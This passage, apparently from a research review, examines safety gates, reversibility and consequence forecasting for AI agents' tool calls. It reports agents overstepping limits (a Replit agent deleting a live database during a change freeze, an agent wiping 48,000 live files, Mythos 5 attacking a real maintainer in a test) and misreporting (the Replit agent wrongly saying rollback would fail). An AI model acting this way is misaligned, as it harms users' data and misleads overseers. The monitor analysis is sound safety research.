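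The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that POLAR does not simulate the state after the call or try the recovery sequence. If the expert forgets to record that a tool also sends an email, the gate may approve an action that nobody can undo.

### Counting the tools that allow an undo

Reversibility can also describe a whole task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They define the *reversibility ratio* of a task $T$ as

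$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools that change nothing or allow an exact undo}}{\text{number of tools available for } T}.$$

The shop's agent might have ten tools: six that only read, one that edits drafts it can restore, and one each for deleting records, sending emails and issuing refunds. The ratio would then be 0.7. If the shop saved the affected rows before every deletion so that it could restore them exactly, the ratio would rise to 0.8.

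The ratio is meant to indicate how difficult it will be to change plans. In one of their tasks, an agent has already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue. The agent can send a correction, but even a better planner or a larger model couldn't unsend the proposal. Zhai and colleagues conclude that developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding ways to cancel an action or by postponing irreversible steps.

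The experiment used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, on three kinds of task with simulated tools. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. One version of the agent was told about the change at the start, while another was told midway and had to repair its earlier work.

| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Learned midway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
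| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

Learning about the change midway hurt performance more when some tools did not allow an exact undo, but the loss did not keep growing as the proportion of tools with an exact undo fell. Even the agent that knew about the change from the start did worse when that proportion was low, so those tasks may have been harder.

The ratio counts tools without accounting for how often the agent uses each one. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least $1-\rho$ of an agent's actions will have unavoidable negative consequences, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for email has a ratio of 0.9 and could still spend most of its time sending emails. The ratio also gives a cancelled hotel booking the same weight as an unrecoverable payment.

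### An agent that was wrong about its own undo

Developers who ask an agent whether an action can be undone may get a wrong answer. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that offers tools for building software with AI, deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, that a rollback would not work.

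Lemkin did recover the data. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, later said the false claim had nearly prevented the recovery. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

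People can make the same mistake. After the PocketOS deletion, the cloud provider first indicated that it could not recover the database. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the provider later restored the data, apparently in full, and then extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before permanently deleting data. Such a delay can make a deletion recoverable without changing the agent or its command.

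Who can undo the action also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026. Claude reported that it had not restored the files and asked whether Baude could restore them from Dropbox, which is how they were recovered. The deletion was recoverable, but not by the agent alone, so it would be R3 instead of R1.

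A gate should therefore get information about recovery from the systems that store the data, and test the recovery beforehand. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies a similar principle in its user interface. Before a rollback, the interface uses the record of completed actions to preview which steps the rollback would restore, and marks the effects that it cannot reverse.

### Reversible is not the same as safe

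The original filter does not require actions to be reversible. It lets a car keep driving as long as the car can still come to a stop, even though the distance already driven cannot be undone. A gate that requires a way back to the earlier state is stricter and blocks a lot of useful work. For example, a shop may want its agent to issue a refund or answer a customer's email, even though those actions may be irreversible.

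A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. The PocketOS data was recovered, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, which effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes cannot replace a judgement of how severe an action is or whether the agent has permission for it.

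Disclosure is the clearest case in which a backup cannot help. If the agent makes the customer list public for a minute, the shop can restore the old permissions, but it cannot retrieve any copies strangers made. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assign R4 to any call meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if someone could delete the message later.

Waghmare and Sufi treat incidental notifications differently and judge the call by whether its main change can be undone. If the shop's platform automatically emailed customers about account deletions, the DELETE could still qualify for R1 with a saved copy, even though nobody could recall the emails. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

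Calls that are reversible on their own can also be irreversible together. Suppose the agent deletes the backups of the customer table to free up space. The live table still holds all the data, so the shop could make new backups. Deleting customers from the live table is reversible too, but only while the backups exist. A gate that labelled both calls R1 in advance would allow both, and the data would be gone. The session guard would not help, because it checks for an agent that reads data and then sends something out.

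A single cleanup can do the same damage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer who had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 links to folders of live files. When the agent cleared the copy, it followed the links and deleted about 48,000 live files, along with the Git data that could have restored them. To prevent this, a gate would have to check before each call which files the deletion would actually reach, and confirm that the backup would survive.

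## Can the consequences of a tool call be forecast?

Every design except fixed limits on what the agent may do relies on some kind of forecast, even a gate that checks only whether someone could undo an action. Critics of forecasting have measured how often language models fail to predict a rule violation, while supporters have measured how closely models can reproduce a program's next output. Both groups' results can be right because these are different tasks.

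### Foreseeing violations in recorded runs

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts separately from the agents that act on them, using recorded runs from two benchmarks. HarnessAudit covers digital work, with rules about which tools and data an agent may use and where it may send information. IS-Bench covers simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, which the agent should switch off first.

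A forecasting model received the run so far and the next proposed action. It then had to judge whether a particular action in the recording would break a safety rule, and which rule. Let $y_t$ be 1 if action $t$ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. At horizon $h$, the correct answer is

$$y_{t+h-1}.$$

At horizon 1, the model judges the proposed action, and at horizon 6 it judges the fifth action after the proposed one. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version that contains personal details, and then acknowledges the result. The correct answers for horizons 1 to 4 are safe, safe, risky and safe, so the model has to identify the step at which the violation occurs.

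The models forecast up to six actions ahead for HarnessAudit and three for IS-Bench. The seven models included GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers had trained to predict how software responds. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model received either the full rules for the task or rules extracted from a training set of tasks. For household tasks, there was a third version in which the model received only general safety advice. The model either judged the later action directly or first predicted every step in between.

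Zhao and colleagues plot the scores as curves and describe the main patterns in words.

| Score | What it measures | At longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all judgements that are correct | Often fairly stable |
| Risk recall | Share of violations that the model flags | Drops sharply for several models after the first action |
| Agreement on the rule | Of the actions that the recording or the model marks as violations, the share for which the model names a rule that was really broken | Drops sharply for several models after the first action |

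Not every curve falls steadily, and some household curves recover at later horizons. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, recall and agreement were lower at every later horizon than at the first, whichever rules and method it used. At the sixth action, with the full rules, this model was more accurate when it predicted step by step than when it judged directly, but it caught fewer violations. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged directly, which suggests that training on how environments behave may help.

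Giving the model the full rules could also improve recall and agreement without producing the highest accuracy. In the household tasks, the model most often combined high accuracy with weak recall when it had only extracted rules or general advice.

The drop at longer horizons is weaker evidence against a safety filter than it seems. To judge the fifth action after the current one, a model must predict both the agent's intervening actions and their effects. In the original filter, a known backup policy chooses every action after the first, so the filter doesn't have to predict those choices. Similarly, a gate for the DELETE only has to predict whether a restore would still work afterwards. A violation five steps later may also have nothing to do with the DELETE.

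The result counts against filters such as SafePred, which Chen and colleagues designed to catch harm that appears late in a task. But at horizon 1, the test involves little forecasting. The model mainly has to compare a proposed action with a rule, so a good score there doesn't show that it could predict what a command will do to a database.

### What error rates mean when harm is rare

A model can miss most violations and still have high accuracy, because safe actions usually far outnumber unsafe ones. If 100 of 10,000 tool calls are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate.

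Now suppose a second monitor has a risk recall of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.5 percent. It catches 70 of the harmful calls and wrongly flags about 446 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 95.2 percent, lower than that of the monitor that does nothing. If $p$ is the share of calls that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

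$$\frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.70}{0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.99 \times 0.045} \approx 0.14.$$

About six of every seven alarms would therefore be false. An employee reviewing them would probably soon start approving calls without reading them. Even if the monitor named the right rule for all 70 harmful calls it caught, its score for agreement on the rule would be only $70/(100+446)$, or about 13 percent, because false alarms count as disagreements.

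False alarms also accumulate over a task. In a harmless task of 50 calls, the chance of at least one false block is

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{50} \approx 0.90,$$

if the errors are independent. In practice, one misunderstanding may affect many calls in the same task. Fewer tasks would then have a false block, but those that did would have several.

The gate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2 percent per call to keep the chance of a false block at about 10 percent per task. With the same recall, about 78 percent of its alarms would then be correct. For comparison, SafePred wrongly flagged 44.4 percent of harmless runs in Lin and colleagues' test.

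A monitor with many false alarms could still prevent a lot of harm. If 1 percent of calls are harmful, a task of 50 calls has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one. A monitor with 70 percent recall would reduce the chance that a harmful call gets through to about 14 percent, if errors are independent and the agent replaces each blocked call with a harmless one. Whether this reduction justifies the interruptions depends on how much damage a harmful call does and how easily the agent can recover from a false block.

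### Predicting what a program will return

The best evidence for forecasting comes from models trained on records of how environments respond. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to predict the next text an agent would see in five simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and software tools' replies (StableToolBench).

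A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model given three examples, with a trained Qwen2.5 model of about 7 billion parameters.

| Environment | Full starting state given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained Qwen2.5 | Consistency over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Yes | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Yes | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
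| TextWorld | No | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | No | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | No | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

The exact-match rule makes some predictions look worse than they are. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, and the trained model's predictions for StableToolBench had a word-level F1 score of 79 percent even though fewer than half matched exactly. But StableToolBench is the closest of the five environments to ordinary tool calls. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs in the three simplest environments, but it improved up to about 70,000 runs in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench.

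The last column of the table shows whether small errors build up. Agents completed whole tasks inside the predicted environment, and Li and colleagues then replayed their actions in the real one. A consistency of 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded as often as agents working directly in the real environment. The figures for the first three environments are high, so errors need not build up as quickly as multiplying error rates would suggest. However, the score records only whether the task succeeded, so a forecast could miss a harmful side effect without lowering it.

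Consistency was also much lower for some weaker agents. In WebShop it was 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, which behaved differently from GPT-4o, the agent that produced the training runs. In a separate SciWorld experiment, replacing some of GPT-4o's runs with runs by other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 0.49 to 0.81. A safety filter could have the same problem if competent agents seldom make harmful calls, because a model trained on their logs may predict routine calls well and harmful ones badly.

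Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on one irreversible step, the checkout in WebShop. Before an agent checked out, the model predicted the result, and the agent went ahead only if the model predicted success. With at most two of these checks per task, all seven agents' success rates rose by 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. The predictions therefore helped agents recognise unfinished or mistaken purchases, but Li and colleagues did not measure harm.

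In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, training models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, including command lines, phones and tools that use the Model Context Protocol. For part of their evaluation, they wrote programs that check whether a model predicts errors, remembers earlier changes and follows instructions about how the simulated environment should behave. The table gives the share of checks passed, with the memory checks also listed separately for GPT-5.4.

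| Domain | Qwen3.5-397B before training | After training | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, memory of earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 67.3% | 72.4% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Web search | 63.5% | 59.0% | 67.0% | 63.4% |
| Command line | 51.8% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Software engineering | 44.2% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Android | 69.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Web pages | 70.2% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 85.2% |
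| Desktop | 54.0% | 58.0% | 67.5% | 54.6% |

Training improved the result in every domain except web search. The paper ranks the trained model second overall on these checks, but the model is fourth in the paper's table, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. In a separate evaluation, a language model compared predictions with the real outputs and scored them from 0 to 100. The best score was 70.1 for tool calls and 37.8 for web search, where a model would have to know the current content of the web.

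These figures are much higher than chance but far from the 0.2 percent false alarm rate that a gate might need. They also can't be converted into a false alarm rate, because a model can get many details of an output wrong and still recognise that a command is safe, or get nearly everything right and miss a harmful deletion.

### Errors that better models would remove

Models make some forecasting errors even when the transcript contains the information they need, so a model that tracked this information better could avoid them. Zuo and colleagues built their automatic checks from cases in which the earlier interaction largely determined the result. On the command line, for example, an agent may change a file and read it again many steps later. GPT-5.4 passed only 53.7 percent of these memory checks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the comparison, passed 56.1 percent.

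Other errors occur when the model lacks knowledge of how common software works. In one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, an agent had to configure a mail server to pass messages to a mailing-list program. It predicted that adding a delivery route would be enough, but the server rejected unknown recipients before it checked the route. The agent tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After training to predict how environments respond, the model predicted the rejection and changed the list of accepted recipients instead.

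On a set of command-line tasks, this training raised the accuracy of the model's explicit predictions from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. The figures cover only steps where the model chose to write a prediction, so its accuracy on other steps may differ. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that models learn something about environments from ordinary text, and that training on interaction records can improve their predictions of what actions will do.

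A third group of errors may matter little to a safety filter. Gupta and colleagues had models predict which database entries would change after each call on their business platform. A predicted change counted as correct only if it gave the exact table, column, old value and new value. All the models they tested, which date from 2025, scored below 30 percent. But 73.5 percent of the errors came from confusing a readable name with the database's internal identifier. A filter could often detect that an employee was about to lose access even if the forecast gave the employee's name instead of an identifier.

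### Errors that come from missing facts

Gupta and colleagues' models also missed some side effects entirely, such as changes to a table of performance measurements when someone reports an IT problem. Given more information about the platform, a model could probably learn its built-in rules, but it could account for a rule that one company's administrator added yesterday only if it could read that rule.

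The usual ways of scoring world models tend to hide this problem. Zuo and colleagues require an exact match for content that the earlier interaction determines, such as the result of a calculation. For facts that already existed on the machine, such as the installed version of a program, they accept any plausible answer, because the model cannot know the real one. This is reasonable when the aim is to train agents in a realistic simulation. But whether the shop's database deletes invoices along with customers is also such a fact, so a plausible but wrong guess could score well and the shop could still lose its invoices.

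Li and colleagues' results also suggest that missing facts limit accuracy. Their model was almost perfectly accurate only in the two environments where it received a full description of the starting state, including details hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Those environments also have simple, fixed rules, so it is unclear which advantage mattered more.

A further experiment with WebShop is more informative because the environment stayed the same. When Li and colleagues gave the world model real search results at the start, its consistency for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Missing information therefore caused most of the drift in that case. Zuo and colleagues similarly found that agents trained in their simulator benefited less when it lacked a sufficiently detailed description of the starting state.

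For the DELETE, reading the database's deletion rules would probably help more than switching to a larger forecasting model. If the gate can also run the command in a transaction and count the missing rows, it hardly needs a language model to predict the immediate effect. A forecast is more useful for systems that the shop can't inspect or copy, but the shop also has the fewest facts about those systems.

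### A test that would separate the two

To find out how much of the problem better models could solve, researchers could run each tool call on a copy of a real system and record what happened. Forecasting models would predict specific facts about the result, such as how many invoices disappear or who receives a message. Each model would make every prediction twice, once with the information a gate normally has and once with the relevant records and configuration added. Errors that disappeared with the extra information would be due to hidden state, and most of the rest would be due to the model.

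The tests should include pairs of systems that differ by a single hidden rule, which makes the same call harmful in one and harmless in the other. To test longer horizons, the researchers would fix in advance what happens after the call, for example by running the nightly billing job and then the restore procedure. The model could then forecast consequences without having to guess the agent's next decisions.

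Evaluations should report risk recall at a very low false alarm rate rather than overall accuracy. A model that raised no false alarm on 1,500 independent harmless calls would have a false alarm rate below 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. About 300 harmful calls would be enough to measure a recall near 70 percent to within roughly five percentage points.

If recall became nearly perfect once the models had the missing facts, the remaining obstacle would be access to those facts. If it stayed near 70 percent, the sceptics would also be right about the models themselves. Neither result would show that a filter using the forecasts improves an agent's behaviour. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports that its critic scored 0.94 at separating failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the critic intervened in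 live runs, one model's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed.

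## Do forecasts make agents act more safely, and at what cost?

Forecasts therefore have to be tested on agents as they act, as well as on recorded runs. Zhao and colleagues ran such tests on the same two benchmarks, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. They ran each agent without forecasts, with an optional forecasting tool, and behind a gate that forecast the results of proposed actions and blocked those it rated too risky. After a block, the agent received the forecast and made a new proposal, which the gate also checked.

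The online comparison covers only four policy models (models that act as agents), although the paper's abstract mentions seven. Seven models were tested as forecasters on recorded runs. By default, each agent's forecasts came from its own model.

### Four agents at work

For digital work, the safety score runs from 0 to 100. An agent loses points for breaking rules about tools, data and the flow of information, up to a limit for each kind of rule. Unfinished tasks can earn partial credit in the completion score. Each table cell lists safety first, then completion.

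| Agent, digital work | No forecast | Optional forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, by an average of 6.7 points, and lowered completion by an average of 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues stress that using forecasts more does not steadily increase safety. This is true of the optional forecasts, which lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it for the other two, but on digital work the gate gave the best safety score every time.

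Some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports three baselines for Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. The evidence that optional forecasts made Qwen less safe looks stronger. Its safety score fell by 3.4 points when it made its own forecasts, by 5.9 when Gemini-3.7-Flash made them, and by 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

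For household tasks, the table first gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and checks confirmed that it acted safely, then the percentage in which it finished the task, safely or not.

| Agent, household tasks | No forecast | Optional forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
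| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

Here the gate clearly helped only Gemini, and it made GLM worse. On average, it changed the safe completion rate by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate fell by 5.5 points when it could consult forecasts, although it never did. The drop must therefore come from chance or from the tool being available, and it is larger than most of the other differences in the table.

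### Why optional forecasts do so little

The agents consulted the forecasting tool in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and in at most 16 percent of household tasks. After consulting it on digital tasks, they changed their next proposal 88 to 95 percent of the time. But unsafe actions became safe ones at a recorded rate of only 0 to 20 percent.

A reassuring forecast can also make an agent less careful. In one run, an agent recognised that submitting a compliance report was irreversible and consulted the forecaster first. The forecaster predicted no violation and zero risk. The agent treated this as confirmation and submitted the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Agents can also foresee some dangers without forecasts. For example, one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

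*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would benefit from forecasts that were always right. Nine vision-language models were given an exact copy of the environment to try actions in. The tasks were two grid games, finding a place in a 3D scene, and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy in 21 percent of episodes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent, and Llama-4-Maverick in nearly all. On a separate set of questions about images, where a video model supplied the predictions, GPT-5 never called the video model.

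Access to the copy did not help most of the models. The average success rate across all nine was 37 percent without the copy and 33 percent with it. The rate fell to 22 percent when the instructions required a simulation before each action. Some agents got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress, and others misread the simulated result. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15 percent.

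The result for compulsory simulation probably overstates the problem, because the published algorithm counts each simulation as a turn and limits an episode to 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 turns per episode, which left about two turns for real moves. GPT-5 simulated much less, and its success rate fell only from 47 to 38 percent. The study also measured success rather than safety, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. It is still good evidence that a correct forecast can be useless to an agent that requests it at the wrong time or doesn't use it properly.

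In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran simulated replays of a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer. Six of the seven models they tested often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even after the researchers made 16 additions to its working notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

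### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the gate's benefit came from the content of the forecasts by altering them on digital tasks. In one version, the agent received irrelevant text instead of the explanation, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. In another, they inverted the whole forecast, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

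The main text reports these tests only for Qwen3.5-27B, but an appendix adds GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini-3.7-Flash. The table again lists safety first, then completion. The appendix describes the irrelevant-text results for GLM and Gemini only by comparison with the real forecast.

| What the gate used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
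| Real forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Real verdict, irrelevant explanation | 88.6 / 71.9 | higher / lower | lower / lower |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

When irrelevant text replaced the forecast's explanation, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The gate still used the real forecast's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the test measures only the explanation's effect. Qwen needed the explanation to complete tasks, but not to break fewer rules. Gemini did worse on both scores without a proper explanation, so agents differ in how much they use the text.

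The inverted forecasts are better evidence that blocking by itself raises the safety score. All three agents scored much higher on safety with inverted forecasts than with no gate. If the gate's benefit depended entirely on accurate forecasts, inverting them should have made the agents less safe. The agents also finished almost nothing, and an agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule. Gemini, for example, had a perfect safety score but a completion score of 4.7.

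Part of the measured safety therefore comes from blocking actions and making the agent try again, but how large a part is unknown. With real forecasts, Qwen's completion score was only 1.2 points lower than with no gate, so inactivity alone can't explain its 8.3-point gain in safety. The forecasts may have helped the gate block the right actions, or an agent may choose more carefully after any rejection. The altered forecasts can't separate these two explanations because none made the gate block at random.

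Sandbox results were no better than ordinary forecasts for Qwen and GLM, but they raised Gemini's safety score by 10.2 points and its completion score by 1.5, which suggests that accurate forecasts can help some models. Zhao and colleagues note that violations continued even with sandbox results, and conclude that verifying one action does not make the whole run safe. But the gate checks later proposals too, so the remaining violations probably involved rules that the sandbox's checks did not cover, or actions that the gate did not check.

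The tests of JANUS also suggest that the content of forecasts can matter when a guard has learned to use it.

### The price of checking every action

The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as no forecast on digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

| Mean tokens per task | No forecast | Optional forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital work | 134,711 | 288,096 | 850,448 |
| Household tasks | 44,681 | 45,675 | 140,806 |

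Much of this is repetition, because the model has to process the history and the rules again for each forecast, and each blocked action leads to another proposal and forecast.

Whether the gate is worth its price depends on what it prevents. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, it would add about 72 cents to a digital task. If it prevented one serious accident in every 1,000 tasks, each prevented accident would cost about $716, which is a low price for keeping the shop's customer records but a high one for avoiding a misfiled document. The unfinished work could cost more than the tokens, since a 3.6-point fall in completion is equivalent to losing 36 whole tasks in every 1,000.

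Checks that don't simulate actions can require much less computation. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model that judges each tool call directly. On AgentDojo, the guard took 0.6 seconds and generated 196 tokens per call, and its checks took up about 7 percent of the time for a task. The token count is not directly comparable with the one from Zhao and colleagues, who also counted the text that the models read.

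The shop could reduce the cost by forecasting only the actions where a mistake would be serious. Listing the database's tables needs no forecast, but the DELETE probably justifies several.

### Advice and binding gates

A forecast that the agent is free to ignore should not be the main protection against serious harm. Agents often don't ask for one, and when they do, they may treat a forecast of no risk as permission to act. If a developer offers forecasts as advice, specific facts, such as "This command would delete 312 customers who ordered by telephone this year", are probably more useful than a risk score. A forecast of no risk should not replace the employee's confirmation or any other check.

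For the same reason, a gate should enforce its decision outside the agent. The replays at the AI Security Institute suggest that asking a separate question may produce a sounder answer than the agent's behaviour would imply. A gate could ask that question before each risky call and act on the answer. It would still need other safeguards, because Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was not real when asked directly.

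The explanation is still worth sending, mainly because it helps the agent finish its task. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and does not forecast. On τ²-bench, agents succeeded in 72.7 percent of tasks without the guard, 68.9 percent with a bare refusal, and 70.9 percent with an explanation. The rate with an explanation was not significantly different from the rate without the guard. No denied call was executed with either message.

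In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) also found that an agent can recover after a warning. Their guard checks each tool call before it runs and sends its reasoning to the agent instead of ending the task. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average, and agents completed about 10 percent more of their legitimate work under prompt injection attacks. Like LEANGUARD, the guard does not simulate the future.

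Asking an agent to try again does not always work. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models become more likely to propose a call after seeing it fail. Most of the effect remained when the transcript recorded the failure of a different but similar call, which suggests the models were copying text from their context.

A gate may also allow an action it previously blocked if the agent proposes it again. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pouring and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulator did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its output still described the strip as live. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

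To prevent this, a gate could keep blocking an action until the fact that led to the block changes. If it blocked the DELETE because telephone customers would lose their accounts, it should also block a reworded command as long as those customers are still on the list.

### The missing control

To measure what the forecasts themselves contribute, researchers need a gate that blocks at random but as often as the real one. After each block, the agent should receive a message of the same form and length and have the same number of further attempts. Let $S_0$ be the safety score without a gate, $S_r$ the score with the random gate, and $S_f$ the score with the forecasting gate. Then

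$$S_f - S_0 = (S_r - S_0) + (S_f - S_r).$$

The first bracket is the effect of interrupting the agent, and the second is the effect of choosing the right moments and giving the right reasons. Qwen's score rose from 76.8 to 85.1 with the gate. If a random gate had raised it to 82, 5.2 of the 8.3 points would have come from interruption and 3.1 from the forecasts.

Matching the rate takes some care, because each interruption changes what the agent does next. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tests a system that hands control to a language model when another agent starts repeating itself. For comparison, the researchers let the language model take over at random, adjusting the probability over several rounds until it acted about as often as in the real system. The messages could be modeled on the placebo feedback in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026),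 a study of software testing. That feedback has the same template, history length and number of rounds as the real feedback, but its contents are shuffled.

Work on code repair suggests that controlling for the number of attempts can change the conclusion. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave small models feedback from running their faulty programs. With the same number of attempts, this did no better than generating fresh answers without feedback.

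A second control would use the same model to judge each action against the rules without forecasting its consequences. The comparison between SafePred and HarmonyGuard came close to this, but they also give different advice. Researchers should run every version several times on the same tasks. In Ray's paired runs with and without a gate, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 38 to 9 in 389 runs. A gate with a weak 7-billion-parameter judge led to about as many new successful attacks as it prevented.

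The results should include the share of calls blocked and the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. The household benchmark already reports a measure like the second, which gives an idle agent no credit. If a random gate matched the forecasting gate on that measure, developers could drop the forecaster and keep the request to try again, which would avoid most of the extra token use.

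## Is there a safe action to fall back on?

When a car's safety filter rejects an action, it can usually brake fully instead. A gate for tool calls has several possible fallbacks, and whether each is safe depends on what the agent has already done.

Suppose the shop's agent has split its cleanup into three steps. It has removed the old customers from the newsletter service and cancelled their stored payment details with the payment provider. Now it proposes the DELETE. The gate finds that some of these customers still order by telephone, so it rejects the command. The gate could then do any of the following.

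| Fallback | Safe when | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Nothing harmful happens while the agent does nothing | Tonight's billing job tries to charge customers whose payment details are gone |
| Block the call and ask the agent again | Every later proposal passes the same gate | The agent deletes the records with a script that the gate does not check |
| Substitute a safer action | The substitute serves the same purpose | Marking accounts inactive keeps data that a customer had a legal right to have erased |
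| Undo or compensate | The shop can restore the earlier state or make up for the loss | The payment provider has already erased the card details |
| Hand over to a person | The system stays acceptable until the person answers, and the person understands the choice | The employee has gone home, or approves the DELETE without reading it |

### Stopping

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT always leads to safety, so their search for a filter can always fall back on a list that permits only HALT. If halting in some state causes harm with probability $h$, no filter can certify a risk below $h$ from that state, because HALT is on every list and the worst-case agent can choose it. To meet a budget smaller than $h$, the filter would have to keep the agent from reaching that state.

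Pandya and colleagues argue that inaction can be harmful, as when their driving agent declines to steer. Both positions fit the environments their supporters tested. A simulated file system stays as the agent left it, but a car keeps moving. The shop's database resembles the file system until the agent makes its first change. Once the agent has cancelled the payment details, the database is more like the car, because the billing job will run tonight even if the agent does nothing.

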